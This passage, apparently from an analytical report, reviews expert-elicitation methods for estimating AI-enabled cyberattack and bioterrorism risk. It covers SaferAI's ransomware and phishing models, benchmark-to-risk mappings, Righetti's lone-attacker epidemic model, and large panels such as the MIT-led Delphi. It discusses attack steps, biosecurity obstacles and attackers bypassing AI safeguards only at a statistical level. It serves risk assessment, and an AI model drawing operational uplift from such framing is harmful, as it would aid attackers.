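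This explanation rests on two observations about different panels, and the second may not stay true. The models' early mistakes came at least partly from gaps in knowledge, which shrink with each generation, and beginners are getting more used to asking AI for help. If laboratory results improve to match the test scores, the forecasters who cut their estimates after the trial will have overreacted to a delay.

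The two errors also biased the risk estimates in the 2025 survey in opposite directions. The baseline of 0.3% was too low because forecasters expected AI to pass the test later than it did, and the conditional forecast of 1.5% was too high because they expected a model that passed to be very useful in a laboratory. Correcting both errors would bring the estimates closer together, but the trial is too small to show where between them they would meet.

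## Expert panels that supply the numbers for attack models

Each forecaster in the biology surveys gave a single figure for the chance of an epidemic. Nobody had recorded how much of that figure depended on beginners, so when far fewer beginners succeeded in the laboratory trial than forecasters had expected, it was hard to say how much the figure should change. Experts can instead estimate each factor in the risk separately, and a computer can multiply their estimates. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used this method for cyberattacks, and Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 survey, has used it for bioterrorism.

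### How small increases multiply

SaferAI's cyber models use the same four factors as the hospital example, in which 200 groups each attacked five hospitals a year, 7% of attempts succeeded, and each success cost $3 million. If AI raised every factor by a fifth, 240 groups would each make six attempts a year, 8.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost $3.6 million. Someone might reasonably ignore any one of these increases, but together they multiply expected harm by about 2.07 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), from $210 million a year to about $435 million.

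The probability of success is usually a product too, since an attacker has to complete several steps. Five steps with a 59% chance each give an overall chance of about 7%. If AI raises each chance to 65%, the overall chance rises to about 12%.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. If a panel overestimates each of the four factors by 20%, the model's estimate of harm will be about twice the true value. But some mistakes cancel if the analyst only wants to know how many times larger the risk becomes. If there were 600 criminal groups instead of 200, expected harm would be three times higher both with and without AI, and the ratio would still be 2.07. So a model like this is better at estimating relative uplift than yearly losses in dollars, which makes it harder to compare the result with a risk threshold.

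### The March 2025 pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the approach on one step of one attack. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company, installs malware and steals money or data. The experts estimated the probability that the group successfully creates and deploys the malware. The organisers gave them a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

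To connect this probability to something measurable, the organisers used Cybench, a benchmark of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by its "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. The organisers picked five puzzles with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts how likely the group was to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest task its AI model could solve. The experts assumed that the attackers had full access to the model's abilities, whatever its safeguards.

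Of the 20 experts that SaferAI invited, 11 accepted, seven answered everything, and the organisers discarded two of those because they had misread the question. The whole exercise took two hours online. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle, enough to read a description, write down an estimate, talk for five minutes and revise. These are the final estimates of the five whose answers counted:

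| First solve time of the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2025 raised the attackers' chances from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise them to between 40% and 65%. The second range averages the views of two groups, and no participant held the averaged view. Group A thought such a model would almost triple the attackers' chances, while Group B thought it would raise them by half.

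Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can do hard technical work would help them a great deal. Group B argued that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. The virology test raised the same dispute in biology about how much a high score means outside the test.

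Five people are too few to tell whether the sceptics happened to land in the same group or discussion led the groups to different answers. There are signs of both. Group A's estimates were already slightly higher on the first puzzle, before any discussion. But on the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. A single panel would have hidden this problem because it would have produced only one answer.

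Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, but they did not always do so. One expert rated a model that could solve the two-hour puzzle as less useful to criminals than one that could solve the 42-minute puzzle, because the harder puzzle looked tedious and relied on a narrow trick. Others asked how well the company defended itself, how much time the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The question specified none of this, and Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making different assumptions. They advised researchers to measure uplift directly where they can, and said that more competition puzzles would not help.

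### Nine scenarios and one human panel

In December 2025 SaferAI published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine complete attacks. The attackers range from an amateur who sends fraudulent invoices to the best cyber unit of a major state, and the attacks include data theft, ransomware, sabotage of power networks and espionage.

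Each model has the four factors and breaks the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so the experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the attacker has completed the one before. The baseline values are for a world in which attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. They come from police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases. One specialist reviewed each model.

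Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million in resources attacks firms of 75 to 250 employees with ransomware and seeks an average payment of about $100,000. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts with an established record or experience of similar studies, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol over two rounds. Superforecasters moderated an online workshop between the rounds.

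The workload probably explains some of the refusals. The experts had to estimate each of the ransomware model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of the protocol's four numbers and a written reason. The process takes weeks or months. To shorten it, the organisers did not ask about factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

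That cut is sensible for any one step, because a step that starts at 85% can improve by at most 18% in relative terms. It matters more when several steps are cut. If AI made three such steps certain to succeed, the attack's overall chance of success would rise by 63%, and the experts would have had no opportunity to report it.

### From a panellist's range to a distribution

A computer can't multiply opinions such as "probably 240, but it could be a lot more", so the analysts turn each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

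mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The most likely value *m* is the expert's best guess. If the expert is 80% sure that the number lies in some range, the computer calculates the ends *a* and *b* that put 80% of the probability inside that range. These ends therefore lie further out than the expert's own limits.

Suppose an expert's best guess is that 240 groups would attack hospitals, and the fitted distribution runs from 100 to 900. The mean is (100 + 4 × 240 + 900) / 6, or about 327, which is well above the best guess because the number could be much higher than 240 but not much lower. Murray and colleagues treat best guesses as most likely values because elicitation research has found that people tend to report those. Multiplying the best guesses directly would therefore understate expected harm whenever the uncertainty is mostly on the high side.

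The next step is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, never combining one expert's number of attackers with another's probability of success.

Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the disagreement between experts. This matters because experts who are pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert expects 200 groups and a 5% success rate, and a more pessimistic one expects 400 groups and 15%. If each group attacks once, the first expects 10 successful attacks and the second 60, for an average of 35. If the model mixed their answers freely, it would also produce combinations that neither expert believes, and the average would be 30.

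Drawing equally from each expert's estimates gives a lot of influence to whoever has the highest ones. In the human panel's simulations with AI, the mean loss was above the 75th percentile, so fewer than a quarter of the outcomes were as bad as the mean. Each of the nine experts supplies a ninth of the draws, so two panellists with high estimates could account for most of those outcomes. The study's main charts use the mean to show uplift.

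### Where the panel disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of how many criminals would attack, how often, and at what cost to the victims varied widely, and varied more as the AI model in the question became more capable. Their estimates of the probability of success at each step were closer together, and the spread stayed about the same for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues point out that this difference may arise partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit.

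The arguments at the workshop suggest that estimating the number of attackers and the number of attempts takes more than arithmetic. Experts disagreed about whether AI would increase the number of attackers. Some said that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is not technical, because newcomers usually need an established gang to accept them and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously from a name they know. One gang had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that AI would allow newcomers to do without a gang, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts agreed that AI would speed up the slow technical work, but disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack more often, since that draws attention. Both disagreements are about how criminals behave, and a model's score on a set of puzzles is very weak evidence about that.

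The experts also disagreed about which gangs' success to count. Some said a gang at this level must already be competent, so AI adds little. Others replied that AI would help weaker gangs and so raise the average. One participant thought it likely that a few gangs carry out most of the attacks, in which case helping the weaker ones would change the total much less.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean, since someone with an outlying answer should normally be less sure of it. They calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the mean for each expert. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges appropriately and others hardly did. This is a much weaker test than Cooke's seed questions because it compares the experts with one another and not with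 the truth. A lone expert who is right and sure of it would do badly.

Some answers did not make sense. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline they had been shown. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The first may have believed that AI would make the attackers worse, but more likely lost track of the baseline somewhere among the 50 questions, as the study also suggests.

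### What the benchmark scores stand for

To apply the panel's answers to a real AI model, an analyst has to decide which task is the hardest it can solve. This involves some guesswork, because models do not pass tasks in order of difficulty. For Cybench, the study used the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 37 puzzles it attempted. The analysts assumed that it would have failed the other five in the full set of 42, and treated it as able to solve the easiest 48%. That puts its limit at a puzzle that took the fastest human team 45 minutes. But the panel had answered questions about only five Cybench puzzles, and the hardest of those below the limit took the fastest team 11 minutes. The panel's result for "state-of-the-art" AI therefore describes a somewhat weaker system.

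The other benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no measure of difficulty, so the analysts had a language model rank the 47 flaws in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked one expert to check part of the list. The best system they knew of had found the flaws ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113, so they looked for the longest run of flaws, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The first 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. It had actually found only two of those 14, and the other three it found were much harder.

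Scores on both benchmarks had been rising quickly. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% by that autumn. On BountyBench, the best detection score rose from 5% to 12.5%, although the second figure counts the best of three attempts and the public ranking had not kept up with new models. These scores date from October 2025 or earlier, and AI models have become considerably more capable since, so the study's state-of-the-art setting now describes an old generation of systems. Anyone using its figures would have to enter current scores. For a model that can solve nearly every task in both benchmarks, the relevant setting is the one the study calls saturation, where the experts were least sure.

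### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it, and higher still at saturation. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others their success rate or the damage they caused. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The organisers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine is less impressive than it sounds, and the two exceptions are the surprising result. Human experts also worked on only one scenario. The estimates for the other eight came from simulated experts, which were language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity specialists would.

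The exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where expected harm fell when attackers got AI. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that current AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent drop in risk comes from the formula. In the earlier example, replacing the ends of 100 and 900 with 180 and 300 reduces the mean number of attackers by 27%, from 327 to 240, although the most likely number is still 240.

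The largest increase was in the amateur's phishing scenario, which is also the one the benchmarks are least informative about, because neither tests the ability to deceive people. The study lists this as a limitation. It assumes that a model's skill at puzzles and software flaws gives some indication of its skill at writing a convincing email, which is probably true in general because stronger models tend to be better at both.

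The models also leave out defenders, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster, and assume that attackers have got past any safeguards on the AI system. Both choices raise the estimates. Treating each scenario separately lowers them, because a gang in the model can't switch from ransomware to another crime that AI has made more profitable. The National Research Council had criticised the Department of Homeland Security for much the same limitation.

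Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They present the results as illustrations of what such models can provide and invite others to dispute the inputs, though a later proposal for risk thresholds reused some of the figures. They do think the results are useful for comparing risks and seeing which way they are heading. That is reasonable for the ransomware scenario but optimistic for the ranking of the other eight, because the width of a range can change the direction of a result.

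### Righetti's model of lone bioterrorists

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Righetti wrote for GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, applies the same idea to a much rarer event. He models attacks by one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, that start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model has six factors:

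1. how many people have the relevant education and enough money
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
3. what share of those could also overcome practical obstacles, such as screening of DNA orders and the police
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill.

He estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology (about 150,000 worldwide), people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (about 20 million), and everyone else with the money (about 200 million).

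SaferAI had a panel estimate each factor. Righetti instead chooses a value himself after collecting case histories, forecasts and reference classes (better-documented similar events). The forecasts come from the 2025 survey's panel.

He needed to know how long a would-be attacker keeps trying. A database of past bomb plots and biological crimes suggested that about half of the plotters who had worked for a month were still working after three. The survey's median was lower, at about 35%. He also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, mainly to check that his figure was not absurd. He settled on 32% after three months, with the share halving each time the period doubles.

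For the share who could make a virus, the sources disagree far more:

| Source | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve experts in an earlier report | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| The 2025 survey | about 11% | about 1% |
| Error rates in other skilled work | about 13% | about 0.02% |
| Righetti's choice | 20% | 1% |

The survey figures multiply the chance that people persist for a given time by their chance of succeeding after that long. Among graduates, 85% of the expected successes come from people who put in at least six months. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed up beginners a great deal to raise the overall rate, because most would have given up by six months. The last row is his judgement, and a reader who trusts the earlier report more than the survey could defend a figure three times as high for people with doctorates.

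Historical cases are more useful for estimating the practical obstacles. Of 14 twentieth-century terrorist groups or individuals interested in a biological weapon, eight obtained one. In a larger database, 45% of attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals to get biological agents did. None of these figures is specific to viruses, and failed attempts are less likely to be recorded. Several reviewers told Righetti that someone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable and so more likely than average to manage the rest, and he raised his estimates accordingly.

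In the model's AI scenario, AI raises the share of graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1% to 11% and also helps them produce a satisfactory plan of attack. This raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median probabilities were lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

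Such a small change in skill has a large effect because an extra 10% of 20 million graduates is 2 million people, though hardly any of them would ever try. Righetti assumes that three in every 100 million capable graduates try in a given year in the baseline, and six in the AI scenario. He makes the same change for people without degrees. He also doubles the success rate of people with doctorates and raises that of people without degrees tenfold. A rough calculation from his central values suggests that, without the doubling in the share who try, the 1.0% would be about 0.6%. A good part of the seven-fold rise therefore depends on an assumption about motives, which no laboratory trial can check, and not only on 10% more graduates passing a laboratory test.

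His estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The ranges overlap, but much of the uncertainty, such as how likely a released virus is to spread, affects both estimates equally and so matters less for the ratio between them. Active Site's 2025 trial is the closest test so far of the assumption about skill, and it found no sign of a 10-point rise with the models of the time.

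### Splitting the question or asking for the total

The strongest argument for splitting an estimate into parts is that it shows where people disagree. In the pilot, the two groups agreed about the scenario and the baseline and disagreed only about whether competition puzzles resemble real work, a question researchers can investigate. If the same five people had estimated only the total yearly losses, they would have had five different numbers and little to discuss. A model in parts is also easier to update. The result of a laboratory trial changes only one factor in Righetti's model, while the forecasters who saw the 2025 trial had to adjust an overall figure by intuition.

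Splitting the risk into factors also lets modelers use data instead of expert guesses where data exist, for example on how many people have biology doctorates or what ransomware victims usually pay. It makes the effects of safeguards easier to follow too, because screening DNA orders and restricting an AI model's answers change different factors.

The main danger is that the product can be badly wrong even if each estimate looks reasonable. If each of four factors is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be off by a factor of four. If the same expert errs in the same direction every time, it will be off by a factor of sixteen. People also find it hard to estimate the chance of one step succeeding given that the earlier ones did. Suppose an attacker has a 59% chance at the first of five steps, and anyone who passes it has an 80% chance at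 each later step, because passing the first shows competence. The overall chance is 24%, but an expert who ignores the earlier successes and answers 59% every time will arrive at 7%. Both Righetti and SaferAI warn their experts about this or adjust their figures for it, but nobody can tell how well that worked.

A model also includes only the attack routes that someone thought of. The nine cyber scenarios cover only part of the world's cyber risk, and covering more would take many more models, according to the paper that presents them. Righetti's figure leaves out states and larger groups. People who are asked to estimate the total can in principle allow for things that no one has listed, but they may rely on a vague sense that AI makes things several times worse, as the 2025 panel may have done.

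That survey and Righetti's model can be roughly compared because they draw on the same experts. In the survey, the experts directly estimated a 1.25% annual risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Righetti's model, which multiplies separate estimates together, reaches 1.0% after a much smaller gain in skill, and it counts only lone attackers. The comparison is inexact because the survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and Righetti replaced some of the survey's inputs with his own. Still, the direct forecasts seem to rise less steeply with the number of capable people than multiplication would imply. Either the experts did not think through the effect of millions of people gaining this ability, or they doubted that beginners would be nearly as likely to attempt an attack as people who already have the skills.

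A panel could check the two methods against each other by having each member estimate the total first and then the factors. The organisers would show members their own two results before the second round. Someone whose factors multiply to five times their total has made a mistake somewhere and is the best person to find it. Righetti's reviewers came close to this. They gave both kinds of estimate, and their medians were mostly similar to his. But they had his report in front of them, and people's estimates tend to stay close to numbers they have already seen.

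## Large panels on many AI risks, and why the estimates differ so widely

The biological and cyber panels each estimated one kind of attack. Two larger panels have asked hundreds of people about many AI risks at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts on the institute's standing panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. Much of this 70-fold difference comes from what each panel counted as a catastrophe, and some may come from how the organisers averaged the answers.

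### The MIT-led Delphi

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The experts filled in online questionnaires in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, one another's anonymous comments, and a summary written by a language model.

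The panel covered 24 risks, from discrimination to environmental damage. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Giving 15 points to "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance of a catastrophe within five years. Experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

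Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For example, 120 claimed expertise in "dangerous capabilities", which means AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. For "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, the number was 84. These are the panel's average probabilities of a catastrophe for the four risks that scored highest under business as usual:

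| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding these figures would be wrong because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong to both of the first two categories.

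In the MIT panel's estimates, mitigation removed a little under half of the risk from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. In the 2025 biosecurity survey, safeguards removed about two-thirds of the total risk, but its organisers had named the safeguards, while the MIT panel had only the phrase "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues kept the phrase short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular policy or budget, and they accept that experts may have imagined different measures. If one expert pictured voluntary pledges and another compulsory licensing, the 12% averages answers to two different questions.

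The experts may also have been unusually worried, since each rated the risks they had chosen to work on. The whole panel did answer one question, naming the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, so concern about that risk is not confined to specialists. However, the ranking doesn't show whether non-specialists would have put its probability at 21% or at 2%.

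### What counted as a catastrophe

In MIT FutureTech's study, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. The group told experts to rate each outcome by the highest level it reached in any of ten areas of harm, so financial losses alone could make it catastrophic.

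The financial limit is much easier to reach than the limit on deaths. The question asked how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, but didn't say whether the harm had to come from a single event. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would come to about $100 billion without any single disaster. AI plays a part in only some of those crimes, and fraud had its own category in the MIT study. Still, an expert who added up five years of worldwide losses could reasonably give a higher figure for cyberattacks than one who imagined a single enormous attack.

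The scale also left a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no category for it. The researchers had originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

Readers who see only the headline figure will probably think of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and gave the full definition further down. Experts gave a single probability for all ten areas of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% was about deaths.

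MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. The guidelines that Saeri and colleagues cite for this come from two American agencies that build dams, and mainly concern deaths from dam failures. A limit on deaths doesn't transfer easily to the probability of a catastrophe when a large financial loss can count as one. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a reference level, not an objective threshold, and say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. That caution is hard to reconcile with using the figures to show that a risk is intolerable.

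### The ninth wave of a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people new questions every month or so in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, so most of them do not specialise in catastrophic risk. The ninth wave, on major harms, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

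On one question, participants estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The superforecasters' estimate was slightly higher than the experts', although in the 2022 tournament superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about human extinction. This is possibly because an event that kills 50 people resembles industrial accidents, whose frequency forecasters can look up.

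The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from people deliberately using AI as a weapon or from transport accidents. The 62% is therefore mainly a forecast of accidents and cyberattacks, and is of little use for estimating the risk of epidemics.

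For a much larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, experts gave these median probabilities that AI would be the cause:

| By | Slow AI progress | No assumption | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute summarises risk as roughly fivefold higher in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

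The cybercrime question used the same two scenarios. The median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if progress was slow and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it was rapid. Experts also saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

These forecasts fall below the recent trend. Reported losses slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median expert expected even with rapid progress. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, since a rise in reported losses can partly reflect more victims coming forward. The $24 billion difference between the scenarios covers only the effect of more capable AI and of whatever else would differ if AI advanced that quickly.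 It leaves out some of AI's effect on cybercrime because criminals have AI in the slow scenario too.

### A vote share described as a probability

The forecasts that assume no particular pace of progress lie between those for slow and rapid progress, as they should. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities and one forecaster held all the median views, the 2030 figures would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, because 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is about 0.3%. The panel's first report did not give this probability directly, though it seemed to.

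*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030. But the panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress that had taken place. The 23% was a forecast of a vote share, like an election forecaster's estimate that a party will win 23% of the vote.

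The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability they give to rapid progress. For example, a forecaster might see a 10% chance of rapid progress. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it does not, because people judge progress differently. Their best forecast of the vote share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. Another forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. They would answer 20% while giving rapid progress a probability of 0%.

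The institute asked the unusual question so that it could score the forecasts later by counting votes, because nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid". But respondents had to remember to forecast the votes while reading several pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one later said that he had given his own probability instead. The published average probably mixes the two kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

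Outside readers noticed the problem within days of the report's release. They also pointed out that calling a scenario the "best match" is weaker than saying it will happen, since the closest of three descriptions can still be a poor fit. Connacher Murphy agreed that the report should have included that qualification. The institute then rewrote the sentence to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The new sentence describes the result correctly, but it doesn't provide the probability that the first version appeared to give. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the ninth wave's figures do not depend on it, but anyone combining the slow and rapid forecasts would need weights from another source.

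### The estimates side by side

The table sets the two large panels beside the specialist studies. The MIT and cyber pilot figures are means, and the others are medians.

| Respondents | Harm | Period | Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | One year (2028) | People, with or without AI | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
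| 11 reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model | Epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths | One year | Lone attackers | 0.1%, or 0.6% if AI spreads laboratory skill |
| Five experts in SaferAI's cyber pilot | Malware successfully deployed against a company | One attack | A criminal group | 25% without AI, 30% to 35% with early 2025 models |
| 84 experts, Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Five years | People using AI as a weapon | 21.0%, or 12% with mitigation |
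| 120 experts, Saeri and colleagues | As above | Five years | AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5%, or 12% with mitigation |
| Standing panel, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | To the end of 2050 | AI | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| Experts on the same panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | To 2030 | AI | 0.3% |
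| Experts on the same panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | One year (2031) | Any | $46 billion (slow AI progress), $70 billion (rapid) |

The two 0.3% figures in the table measure unrelated things. The biosecurity survey's figure is the baseline risk for a single year, while the standing panel's is the chance that AI causes some 800 million deaths over about four and a half years. The cyber pilot's percentages refer to one step in one crime, although they look similar to the MIT panel's.

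### How much of the gap is definition

Much of the gap between the MIT panel's 21% and the biosecurity experts' 0.3% arises because the first figure covers five years and the second covers one. A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, which reduces the ratio from 70 to 14. The 0.3% baseline also assumed nothing about AI. If AI matched top virologists early, the same experts forecast a risk of 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years, which is a third of the MIT figure.

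The rest of the gap could easily come from the kinds of harm each panel counted. The MIT category covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and chemical weapons as well as epidemics, and it counts financial losses. Its death threshold is ten times higher, which would tend to lower its estimate. The two panels could agree completely about epidemics and still have produced these figures.

The standing panel shows more clearly how much a definition can change an estimate, because the same people answered two questions in one survey. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance that by then it would kill a tenth of humanity. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 30.

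Studies that count both deaths and money also differ in how they trade one against the other. Dividing the financial limit by the limit on deaths shows how much:

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT catastrophe | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Institute's definition for forecasts by language models | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Baseline question to the laboratory trial's forecasters | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
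| Standing panel's harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

For a project that began in September 2026, the institute treated $220 billion in losses as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $2.2 trillion, 22 times the financial threshold in the MIT study. An event that meets the MIT panel's definition of catastrophe is therefore likely to do so through financial losses, while a single accident that kills 50 people could easily count as a harm event for the standing panel.

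Estimates also depend on what experts count as caused by AI. The standing panel estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any source as well as from AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI with rapid AI progress and about 30% with slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a state used AI to design a virus it could have designed anyway, the first group would probably call the result an AI catastrophe and the second might not. The MIT study did not ask experts to subtract harm that would have happened without AI, so its figures are not estimates of uplift.

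### Where the panels really disagree

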